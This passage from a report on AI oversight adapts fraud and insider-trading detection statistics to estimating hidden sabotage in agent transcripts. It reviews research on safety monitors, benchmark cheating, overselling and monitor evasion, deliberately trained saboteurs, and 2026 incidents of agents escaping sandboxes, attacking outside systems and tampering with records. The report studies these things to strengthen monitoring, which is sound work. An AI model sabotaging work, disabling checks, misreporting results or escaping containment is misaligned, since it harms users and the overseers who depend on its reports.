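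Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so fear of the new scrutiny could not have prevented them. Suppose that the same share *F* of both groups had committed fraud, that the scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, and that normal monitoring exposed a share *d* elsewhere. Then

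(share of other companies exposed) / (share of former Andersen clients exposed) = *dF* / *F* = *d*

They calculated *d* for four kinds of misconduct.

| Kind of misconduct | Cases in both groups | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected financial reports, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Accounting misconduct in SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |
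| All securities fraud class actions | 63 | 47% |

New auditors were best placed to find the misconduct in the top two rows, so Dyck and colleagues combined those rows into their best estimate, a detection rate of 33 percent with a confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 suggests that about 10 percent were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was ever caught.

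The calculation works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators of fraud from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that the clients were more fraudulent. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference. The scrutiny probably did not expose every fraud, so their estimate of hidden fraud is probably too low. If it exposed only 80 percent, the normal detection rate would be 26 percent instead of 33.

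A more serious objection is that suspicion may have led to more accusations against honest companies, or made new auditors correct more innocent mistakes, which would make hidden fraud look more common than it was. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the fraud is only alleged, because the cases were settled without a verdict and nobody proved intent.

Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, had no such event to exploit. They collected 453 prosecuted US cases of insider trading from 1996 to 2016, of which 365 involved takeovers and 88 involved earnings announcements. A prosecution requires both that someone traded illegally and that the authorities caught them, so

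p(prosecution) = p(insider trading) · p(detection and prosecution | insider trading)

A low prosecution rate could mean little crime or poor detection. To separate the two for insider trading, Patel and Putniņš used variables that should affect only one of them. For example, a spike in trading just before an announcement may attract regulators, but an insider could not have known about it when deciding to trade. A stock's normal trading volume should affect the insider's decision, because it is easier to hide trades in a busy market. A statistical model then estimates the probabilities of crime and detection together, an approach called detection-controlled estimation.

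Patel and Putniņš estimate that insider trading preceded about 20 percent of takeovers and 5 percent of earnings announcements, and that the authorities detected and prosecuted about 14 percent of it in both settings. Detection may be far worse for other offenses. An earlier study they cite, by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, found that the authorities catch only about one in 300 manipulations of closing prices.

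The model's weakest assumption is that the size of the stock price jump when the news comes out affects only the decision to trade, since a larger profit is more tempting. The jump averaged 27.8 percent in takeovers with a prosecution and 15.9 percent in the others. GAO found that the SEC had dropped some referrals because the profits were small, so the jump probably affects prosecution too. The estimates changed little when Patel and Putniņš removed such variables one at a time, though this doesn't directly test whether a variable affects both trading and prosecution.

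The estimates also fit the data only loosely. The authorities prosecuted insider trading in 5.4 percent of the takeovers. If it had preceded 20 percent of them, the authorities would have caught about 28 percent of the cases, twice the model's estimate. The earnings figures seem further off. They imply prosecutions for about 0.7 percent of announcements, so 88 cases would correspond to some 12,000 announcements. Thousands of listed companies report earnings four times a year, so they would make that many announcements within about a year, but the data cover 21 years.

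Patel and Putniņš compared their estimates with the number of informal inquiries the regulators opened each year and found a correlation of about 0.3. They call the correlation strong, but with only 21 years of data it could easily be due to chance.

Other researchers have looked for traces of insider trading in market data instead of court records. *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2017) examined options on the targets of 1,859 US takeovers. In 467 of these, or 25 percent, options trading was unusually heavy during the 30 days before the announcement. At the study's 5 percent significance level, chance alone could explain up to about 93 of the 467.

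Augustin and colleagues then looked for innocent explanations, such as news, rumors, unusual trading in the stock itself, and purchases by activist investors. They found none for 236 takeovers, or 13 percent of the total. The SEC had brought insider-trading cases over only 24 of them.

Treating the remaining 236 as probable insider trading assumes there is no other innocent explanation. In IR Impact's *Shining a light on insider trading during M&A* (2014), which covers an earlier version of the study, Augustin cautioned that some of the activity could be "truly informed traders placing educated guesses". Patel and Putniņš note that the method could also underestimate insider trading, because many insiders buy stock instead of options.

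The SEC's own cases are another reason for caution. The SEC brought cases over roughly 150 of the takeovers, or about 8 percent. The share was 9 percent where options trading was unusual and about 8 percent elsewhere, so unusual options trading barely distinguishes the takeovers that led to a case. Augustin and colleagues suggest that regulators may have overlooked this signal. But it was present in only 43 of the roughly 150 takeovers with a case, so it would have missed more than 70 percent of those cases, some of which involved only stock.

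Capture-recapture needs confirmed cases. If we treated the 467 takeovers with unusual options trading and the SEC's 150 or so as two searches with an overlap of 43, we would estimate that insider trading occurred in about 1,600 of the 1,859 takeovers. That estimate is not credible, since many of the 467 were probably innocent and each innocent one inflates the total.

### Applying these designs to transcripts

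A developer could start some of these studies now, but confirmed sabotage is too scarce for others.

| Design | Data the developer would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random or weighted audit | All unflagged transcripts, each one's chance of selection, and the reviewers' error rates | An affordable sample will probably contain no sabotage |
| Capture-recapture | Confirmed cases from two separate searches, matched by incident | Both searches may miss the same quiet cases |
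| Extra scrutiny, as after Andersen's collapse | Two comparable groups of transcripts, one of them investigated thoroughly | Thorough investigation is expensive |
| Detection-controlled estimation | Probably hundreds of confirmed cases, and a variable that affects only detection | There are only one or two confirmed incidents |
| Unexplained excess, as in options trading | A measurable trace of sabotage, and similar work where an agent has nothing to gain | The excess may have an innocent cause |

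The two searches in a capture-recapture estimate should use different evidence. One team could monitor transcripts while another checks the agents' finished work, for example by recalculating the results of safety tests. Neither team should see the other's findings until both have finished. They should also count incidents instead of transcripts, since the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would otherwise count as 700 cases.

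Extra scrutiny works best when the developer chooses at random which transcripts receive it. An accident like Andersen's collapse may not provide a fair comparison. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, so investigators had good reason to examine those exercises closely. But some of the exercises had open internet access, which made break-ins possible, so a higher rate of incidents there would not mean that ordinary monitoring had missed more elsewhere.

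If investigating a transcript costs $300 and one run in a million involves sabotage, finding ten acts of sabotage by investigating transcripts at random would cost about $3 billion. If 1 percent of runs involve milder acts, such as evading a restriction, investigating 10,000 transcripts would cost $3 million and find about 100 of them. The developer could then check how many of those acts its ordinary monitor had flagged. The resulting miss rate would apply to sabotage only if the monitor misses both kinds of act equally often, and it may well miss sabotage more often because an agent has more reason to hide it.

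Detection-controlled estimation would need far more cases, but a developer could prepare for it by randomly varying the share of transcripts that its monitor reads. If agents can't tell when this share changes, the change affects detection but not their behavior. Few of the variables available to Patel and Putniņš separate detection from behavior as cleanly.

A developer can look for an unexplained excess of errors in one direction without having any confirmed sabotage. It could collect errors that agents introduced into scoring scripts and count how many made the tested model look safer and how many made it look less safe. It could then do the same for scripts where an agent would have no reason to favor either result. If errors lean toward "safer" only where the agent might benefit, some of them may be deliberate. The developer would have to find the errors by rechecking a random sample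 of scripts, because staff are more likely to notice a mistake that produces an alarming result than one that produces a reassuring one.

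## How well do these methods work on AI agents' records?

Nobody appears to have tested PU learning on confirmed sabotage by AI agents, since there are only one or two confirmed incidents. Researchers have instead tested it and several other methods on easier targets: false alarms, cheating on benchmarks, misleading progress reports, and sabotage by models trained to commit it. All of these were far more common in the test data than sabotage is likely to be in a developer's records.

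Testing these methods requires transcripts whose correct labels are known. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a public set of 10,919 labeled transcripts from agents doing software and research tasks. METR released it because developers had few ways to measure their monitors' accuracy. Only a few of its examples of concerning behavior arose naturally, and researchers prompted agents to produce others, so a monitor that detects the prompted examples may still miss natural ones.

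### Finding the false alarms

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao et al., 2026) applies PU learning to the alerts that safety monitors raise about agents. "Positive" here means safe, because the aim is to find false alarms. The confirmed positives are unflagged transcripts known to be safe, and the unlabeled records are the alerts, some of which are false.

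They used two public datasets and three families of monitors, all small AI models.

| Dataset | Monitor | Alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG, smaller version | 56 | 30 (54%) |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 (58%) |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG, larger version | 269 | 122 (45%) |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 (39%) |
| Total | | 510 | 239 (47%) |

False and real alerts often had similar scores, so the monitors' own scores were little help in separating them. For each of the four pairs, the researchers had 40 safe transcripts and 249 to 949 other, unlabeled alerts to train on.

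The monitor accepted all 40 safe transcripts, so they are not typical of the false alarms being sought, which are safe transcripts that it rejected. This is an extreme violation of SCAR, because a flagged transcript had no chance of being among the 40. Its label frequency is therefore zero, and its score can't be corrected by dividing by that frequency. A classifier trained in the ordinary way would learn to imitate the monitor.

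To deal with this, the method represents each transcript by numbers taken from inside the monitor and trains a classifier to separate the 40 safe transcripts from the alerts. The classifier's boundary marks where the monitor starts flagging transcripts, which is different from where behavior becomes unsafe. The method then shifts each safe transcript's numbers toward this boundary to approximate a safe transcript that the monitor almost flagged. It gives less weight to large shifts.

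Next, the program trains a model to rank the safe transcripts above the alerts. This would normally push every alert down the ranking, including the false ones, so the program gives less weight to alerts that already look safe. Models trained from different random starting points still rank the alerts differently, so the program trains three, takes each alert's median rank, and trains a final model to reproduce the combined order.

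A final step moves alerts up or down the ranking based on how closely they resemble groups of safe transcripts and how they compare with one another. This step doesn't train that model further. The adjustment is larger where the three earlier models were likely to agree.

The next table shows results for a reviewer who reads the top 5 percent of each ranking, or 27 alerts in total. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the four pairs. The figures for random order follow from the shares of false alarms above.

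| Ranking | Average precision | False alarms among the top 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.49 | about 13 |
| Monitor's own score | 0.534 | 12 |
| PU learning with the non-negative formula | 0.534 | 12.7 |
| A PU method that models the chance of being labeled | 0.541 | 12 |
| A general-purpose AI model rereading each alert | 0.578 | 18 |
| PULDA, the best existing PU method tested | 0.592 | 17 |
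| The new method | 0.644 | 22.7 |

The new method found 33 percent more false alarms than PULDA within this review budget, but the difference was only about six alerts. The gain was also uneven. On the two TraceSafe pairs, the new method's average precision was about 0.52, compared with about 0.42 for random order. The two standard PU methods in the table did no better than chance at finding false alarms in the top 27, which suggests that ignoring the selection problem, or modeling it in the usual way, helps very little.

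The comparison may also have put the older methods at a disadvantage. The program estimates from its training data how much of the alert pool resembles the safe transcripts. Its estimates ranged from 1 to 2.4 percent, but the true share of false alarms was more than 20 times higher. Yan and colleagues do not present this figure as an estimate of the class prior, but they used it as one in the older methods that require a prior. Multiplying it by eight did not help the best of those methods, but the resulting figure was at most 19 percent, still well below the true share.

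PU learning is well suited to a pool where almost half of the records are hidden positives, which here means safe records. A classifier that treats every alert as unsafe mislabels nearly half of its training data, so a better method has many errors to correct. Confirmed positives are also easy to collect, because most of what agents do is safe. Average precision rose to 0.665 when the number of safe transcripts doubled from 40 to 80, but confirmed acts of sabotage are too rare to double in the same way.

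Yan and colleagues also tried a less balanced pool of 4,054 alerts, of which 638, or 16 percent, were false. The method's average precision fell to 0.287. The top 5 percent of its list, about 200 alerts, contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for PULDA and 34 for the monitor's own ranking. The method still found far more false alarms than the monitor's ranking, but they made up less than half of the alerts at the top of its list, down from 84 percent in the main test.

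The researchers intend the ranking only to set the order in which alerts are reviewed, and a developer should not use it to dismiss alerts unread. In the main test, the top 20 percent of the list contained 65 false alarms and 39 real alerts. Discarding all 104 would have lost 14 percent of the real alerts and raised the share of real alerts among those left only from 53 to 57 percent.

False alarms are easy to find when real alerts are very rare. If a detector has raised nine real alerts and 100,000 false ones, almost any 27 alerts will be false, so a method that finds 27 false alarms has achieved nothing. A developer would instead read the ranked list from the bottom, where the real alerts should be. In the main test, a false alarm ranked above a real alert about 62 percent of the time. At that rate, a reviewer starting from the bottom would read about 38,000 alerts before reaching a typical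 act of sabotage, compared with 50,000 in random order.

### Misbehavior nobody has described

An AI model that judges transcripts can miss misbehavior it wasn't told to look for. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent retrieved the answer to its test from records the organizers had left accessible. The model classified the action as routine, and identified it as cheating only after reading a report that described the problem.

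The tool Hodoscope uses no labels and no description of misbehavior. It searches for actions that are common in one group of agents and uncommon in others. The groups might be different models taking the same test, or one model working under different conditions.

The tool splits each transcript into single actions. A language model summarizes every action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent reason, leaving out details such as file names. Another model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and a standard program uses these to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together. At each point on the map, the tool calculates

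distinctiveness of a group = density of its actions − average density of the other groups' actions

The map shows the most distinctive regions in red, and a reviewer clicks on points there to read the actions. The tool can also rank the actions in a list. It favors distinctive actions that are far from those it has already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar ones.

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. They counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating.

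| Benchmark | Groups compared | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Different models | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | One model and four others | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | One model on possible and impossible tasks | 4 | 91 |

The saving ranged from 6-fold to 23-fold. Two of the tests only rediscovered known problems, but the cheating on Commit0 was previously unknown, which is good evidence that the method can find new problems. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, the scores of five models fell, with the worst-affected model dropping from 50 to 19 percent.

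Summaries helped most on SWE-bench, where without them the reviewer would have read 31 actions instead of three. With a more conventional search for outliers, the reviewer would have read 87, even though the researchers had tuned that search using the correct answers. Cheating was unusual compared with what other models did, but the cheating model did it repeatedly, so the actions formed a dense cluster. Hodoscope looks for such clusters, whereas the outlier search treated all unusual actions alike.

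These counts assume that the reviewer starts with the right group. A reviewer who did not know which of five models was cheating might have to look through the distinctive actions of all five. A distinctive action may also be innocent, since models differ in how they find bugs. Misbehavior that is equally common in every group hardly stands out.

The bigger obstacle to detecting sabotage is its rarity. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. On ImpossibleBench, about 1.1 percent of the actions were cheating. Harmful actions are about a million times rarer in the earlier example, where ten saboteurs take one harmful action each among a billion actions in total. Hodoscope might well have picked out the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because hundreds of copies did similar things, but it would probably miss a single agent that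 altered one scoring script.

A developer can also use what Hodoscope finds to instruct a judge. The researchers chose six examples of cheating on ImpossibleBench, explained what was wrong with each, and added them to instructions that already told four AI models to look for cheating. The ranking score below is the chance that a model rates a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one.

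| Judge | Ranking score, without and with examples | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate, without and with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62, 0.68 | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68, 0.71 | 36%, 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.91, 0.91 | 71%, 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.97, 0.93 | 86%, 58% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges and hurt the strongest one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a stronger model already recognizes these patterns, and that the examples may have made it focus on them and rely less on its own judgment. A classifier trained on a few unrepresentative cases has a similar problem. This was one experiment on one benchmark, and all four judges are now well behind the best models. Even so, developers should check whether adding confirmed cases to a monitor's instructions makes the monitor worse.

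### Counting milder misbehavior

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organization Transluce, looks for misbehavior in about 8,600 real coding sessions instead of in tests. Some sessions come from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's staff. The study measures "overselling", which means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

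For each behavior, staff began with a plain description and a few annotated transcripts. A Claude model expanded these into a rubric, a set of written instructions for judging a transcript, which staff then revised by hand. Another model, Claude Opus 5, applied the rubric. Staff ran it on 100 random sessions, read cases Opus had called severe, and rewrote the rubric where they disagreed with its verdicts. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol make the best argument, for each severe case, that the behavior was absent and decide whether to overturn the verdict. Staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

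The rubric for monitor evasion tells the judge to identify a check, such as a required review, and decide whether it applied to the agent's work. The judge then looks for an act that weakened the check and considers whether the user knowingly authorized that act. A general request to get the job done does not count as permission, and neither does the agent's own opinion that the check was unnecessary. Anthropic's investigators asked similar questions about Opus 4.7, and the rubric shows that a model can be instructed to apply them to thousands of transcripts.

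A case is severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one flagrant case, an agent asked its user 16 questions and received blank answers because of a software fault. It invented a decision for each question and saved them as the user's own. In another case, an agent removed a review requirement so that its code could go live, then restored the requirement.

| Severe cases | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
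|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of about 2 percent for each behavior therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, it is about 1.1 percent. One user also supplied almost half of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had unusually detailed review rules, which gave agents more checks to evade. Because so many cases came from one user, they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

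The judge called almost none of Transluce's own sessions severe, so its false-positive rate on such sessions must be very low. This does not show how often it was wrong about the public sessions, which had more rules to misinterpret. The skeptic could remove false alarms but could not find cases the judge had missed. Transluce found it especially hard to catch agents that misled users by leaving something out, because the judge had to compare the agent's statements with the entire transcript. Transluce also told the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence, so the true rates could be higher.

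Some of these severe cases may meet the definition of sabotage, but the label alone does not establish it. The rubric excludes honest mistakes from the severe category, but either flagrant conduct or serious consequences is enough to qualify, so the agent in a severe case may have done little harm. In many of the monitor-evasion cases, the agent seemed overeager and reasoned that skipping a check was practical. Someone would have to reread each transcript to check that the agent acted knowingly and caused harm before using it as a confirmed positive.

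The study shows that methods of this kind can measure misbehavior at rates of around 1 or 2 percent. At a base rate of 2 percent, the detector from the earlier example would have a precision of about 65 percent instead of 0.009 percent.

### Models trained to sabotage

Researchers can get around the shortage of confirmed saboteurs by training models to sabotage. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic did this to test the company's checks on new models. They instructed a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its responses, and removed the instructions and the private reasoning. They then trained models on what remained, so the models learned to sabotage without being told to.

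The researchers trained three saboteurs, two mainly on subtle sabotage and the third on blatant sabotage. One of the first two also learned from invented documents that described its behavior and gave a motive for it. Two other models had no sabotage training. The researchers call the saboteurs overt because none had been trained to hide from an audit.

An automated auditing agent tested the models in simulated situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts. It scored each transcript for several kinds of bad behavior, calculated average scores for each model, and wrote summary reports. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to study the results.

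| | Saboteurs identified |
|---|---|
| Automated summaries and average scores alone | 1 of 3 |
| Researcher working with the automated results | 3 of 3 |

The researcher was more than 97 percent confident about each saboteur, and less than 50 percent confident that either of the others was a saboteur. Automation alone identified only the blatant saboteur.

The automated agent's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehavior and the rest score 3, the average is 3.07, which is hard to distinguish from 3. All five models, including the two without sabotage training, also misbehaved in odd and unrelated ways, which made the saboteurs even harder to pick out. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest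 scores.

The table may overstate the advantage of having a person involved. Treutlein and colleagues say automation alone would have succeeded if the harmless models had behaved as well as the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. A developer could also program the automation to examine the highest scores instead of the average. Still, the audit shows that developers should not rely on averages to find rare acts, however good the scores for single transcripts are.

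Some of the sabotage was easy to recognize. When asked to repair a crashing program that watches for dangerous AI behavior, the blatant saboteur disabled its checks and reported that the program was fixed. Another saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A real saboteur might do neither, and Treutlein and colleagues expect much more difficulty with a model whose sabotage looks like honest error or one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

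Their grading of the models' work illustrates the first difficulty. One automated grader looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage and also flagged some of the harmless models' work. Another looked only for clear signs of intent and never flagged the harmless models. A developer using the second grader would get few false alarms but would miss a saboteur that made its damage look accidental, such as an agent that left failures out of a safety test.

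The audit was also easier than searching a developer's records, because three of the five models were saboteurs and the researcher had to identify models instead of single transcripts. Someone guessing at random would classify all five correctly about once in 32 attempts. The explicit examples of sabotage make luck an unlikely explanation, but five models and one researcher are too few to estimate how often such an audit would fail.

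### What reaches a person

Anthropic found that new monitors designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness would have caught all but one of the 2026 incidents. These incidents are too few to estimate the monitors' recall.

In everyday monitoring, a method is useful only if it gets the right transcripts to a person. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about 50 transcripts a week (roughly 2,600 a year) reach Anthropic's researchers after a second automated stage removes likely false alarms. This figure doesn't show how many true cases the automated stages discard.

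Milder misbehavior could easily fill those 50 places. If a developer's agents evaded checks as often as those in the public sessions that Transluce studied, about 2,600 transcripts would contain 50 severe cases, and ten million transcripts a week would contain 190,000. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 a week. If ten acts of sabotage looked no more suspicious than those 10,000 cases, reviewers who read 50 at random would have only about a 5 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. The developer would do better to count the milder cases automatically and reserve most of the 50 places for transcripts with signs of both serious harm and knowledge.

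## Which surveillance practices transfer to AI oversight?

A practice from market surveillance is worth copying if the conditions that make it work in markets also hold for AI agents, or if developers could create them. Administrative practices, such as keeping complete records and writing down why someone closed an alert, need the least adaptation. Practices that depend on punishment or past convictions transfer badly.

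### Complete records before clever detection

FINRA can see a trade wherever it takes place and can use the Consolidated Audit Trail to follow each order from start to finish. Brokers and exchanges, rather than the traders themselves, keep these records, so a trader who wanted to hide a purchase would have to alter other firms' books.

Transcripts contain more detail than trading records, but they are less complete and less independent. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished. Agents can also tamper with the record, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face.

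Developers could fix much of this with ordinary engineering. They would need a list of every place where their agents run, including at contractors, and a separate log, which agents can't edit, of network traffic and file changes. Comparing the log with the transcripts would expose missing runs and many falsified entries. This work should come first because detectors can't find sabotage in transcripts they never receive, and because it requires no confirmed cases of sabotage.

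### Working back from a harmful event

FINRA's searches start from an announcement, which identifies the stock, the dates and the trades that made money. A break-in can also give investigators a starting point if the victim notices it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's models days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. But that attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, which may have made it easier to notice. Two of the organizations that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

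Victims also have trouble finding out whose agents attacked them. A broker can name the customer behind an account, but no comparable register exists for agents. Developers could at least run a contact point where victims can submit logs to be compared with the developers' own.

When an agent leaves failures out of a safety test, there is no victim to complain. The developer would need its own way to trigger an investigation, such as regularly recalculating a sample of safety results with independently written scripts. A discrepancy would start an investigation as a takeover announcement does in insider-trading surveillance, by narrowing the search to one file, a range of dates and the runs that changed it. Most discrepancies would be honest mistakes, but investigators would have to examine only a few dozen runs instead of millions.

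### Searching one actor's history

The SEC can search for people whose trades were repeatedly well timed because traders keep the same identity for years and innocent purchases are roughly independent. A single agent run usually ends with its task, so the closest equivalent of a trader is a model version. Suppose a developer finds 20 errors that one model version introduced into scoring scripts, and 17 of them made the tested model look safer. If honest errors were equally likely to make the tested model look safer or less safe, the chance of 17 or more making it look safer would be about 0.1 percent.

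That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but errors by copies of one model often are not. The model may have a habit of deleting incomplete entries, and failed tests may often produce such entries. All 17 errors would then come from the same innocent habit. Investigators would have to check whether the model makes the same errors when neither test result could benefit it.

The history also restarts whenever the developer replaces the model. To use the history, the developer has to label each transcript with the exact model version, the agent that started the run, and any other agents it exchanged messages with. The links between agents would have mattered at OpenAI, where the agents shared a message board.

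### Separating the alert from the finding

In securities markets, FINRA refers cases to the SEC, which investigates, and a court may decide the case. Each stage requires stronger evidence than the one before, and the people who close a case have no stake in the trade.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm seems false. The user knows the task well and can respond quickly, but also wants the work finished and may have been misled by the agent. A developer could let users restart paused work while keeping the alert open until someone outside the project has read the transcript.

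Reviewers also need more than two categories for the final verdict. Anthropic's investigators distinguished recklessness from deliberate harm, and in some cases the evidence may support neither. An "unresolved" category would stop reviewers from recording every unproven case as innocent.

### Flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed

Anthropic has described what can happen when closing alerts becomes routine. Its models learn partly in training environments, simulated tasks that reward success. If a flaw in an environment lets a model earn the reward by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to rule on each one that its monitors flagged. In April, it froze changes for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using for problems including broken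 tasks and opportunities to cheat.

Human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has not published the number of these mistakes, so outsiders cannot calculate the reviewers' error rate. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Wrongly dismissing a flag on a training environment can do more damage than wrongly dismissing an alert about a trade, because the environment continues to reinforce the flagged behavior. To test how serious the damage could be, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The model did not misbehave as much before this training.

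Regulators expect financial firms to account for suspicions they have dropped. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokerage firms to review trades for possible insider trading and promptly investigate suspicious ones. Firms that do investment banking must also send FINRA quarterly reports listing the investigations they opened and how they resolved them. The rule does not require firms to report every alert they close without an investigation, so even in market surveillance a careless first reviewer can go unnoticed. The SEC's records were good enough for GAO to count the agency's reasons for declining referrals.

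An AI developer could require reviewers to record what they read, which innocent explanation they accepted, and what evidence would reopen the case. Someone other than the owner of a flagged environment should clear it. A second reviewer could reread a random sample of closed alerts without knowing the first verdict.

If a developer uses closed alerts as confirmed innocent examples when training a detector, every wrongly dismissed alert teaches the detector to ignore similar cases. Closed alerts should remain unlabeled unless an investigation has established innocence.

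### Tips from people close to the act

Informants contributed to a third of the SEC cases that GAO traced. Insider trading often involves at least two people, and one of them may confess or cooperate with prosecutors. An agent working alone has no accomplice who could inform on it. Agents working together see one another's behavior, but none of the agents whose transcripts investigators studied after the Hugging Face attack alerted a human. Developers could give agents a way to report other agents and test whether they use it. Rewarding reports during training might produce false accusations, so developers would have to do it carefully.

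People outside the company can also report incidents. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In California, members of the public can report incidents through a confidential portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

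Employees are probably the most valuable source, but their legal protection is narrow. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the state's AI safety law left fewer people eligible for protection. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the protected employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice strange edits to a scoring script might not qualify.

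### A body that sees across companies

FINRA contracts with all the US stock and options exchanges to monitor their trading from raw records, so it can recognize a pattern that no single exchange would see. No authority receives transcripts from several AI developers in this way. The nearest equivalent is laws that require developers to report serious incidents, but the developer first has to discover an incident and decide that it qualifies.

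| Law | In force in December 2026? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and attorney general |

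*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) give the starting dates. All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the 72 hours in Illinois begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

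SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law & AI explains the threshold in its proposals for changing SB 53, which appear alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophic incident has to involve 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED reports that the law also excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

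Even a reported incident would teach other developers little. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, a report must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state may share them with other parts of government but, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, not with other developers exposed to the same failure. The public gets an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027.

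The EU's reporting duty applied to the Hugging Face attack, though the legal basis was not straightforward. The law's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. The law may also not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the more natural reason to report this attack was the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9.

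OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A separate EU reporting duty applies to AI systems in high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system for spotting harmful patterns, which is closer to what FINRA does, but the duty is not aimed at a developer's internal agents.

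As of early December 2026, these laws do not appear to have given any developer a confirmed case to learn from. The detailed accounts of the 2026 incidents exist because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish them or let in outside investigators. OpenAI also set the terms for the investigators, who, according to Mission Local, could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

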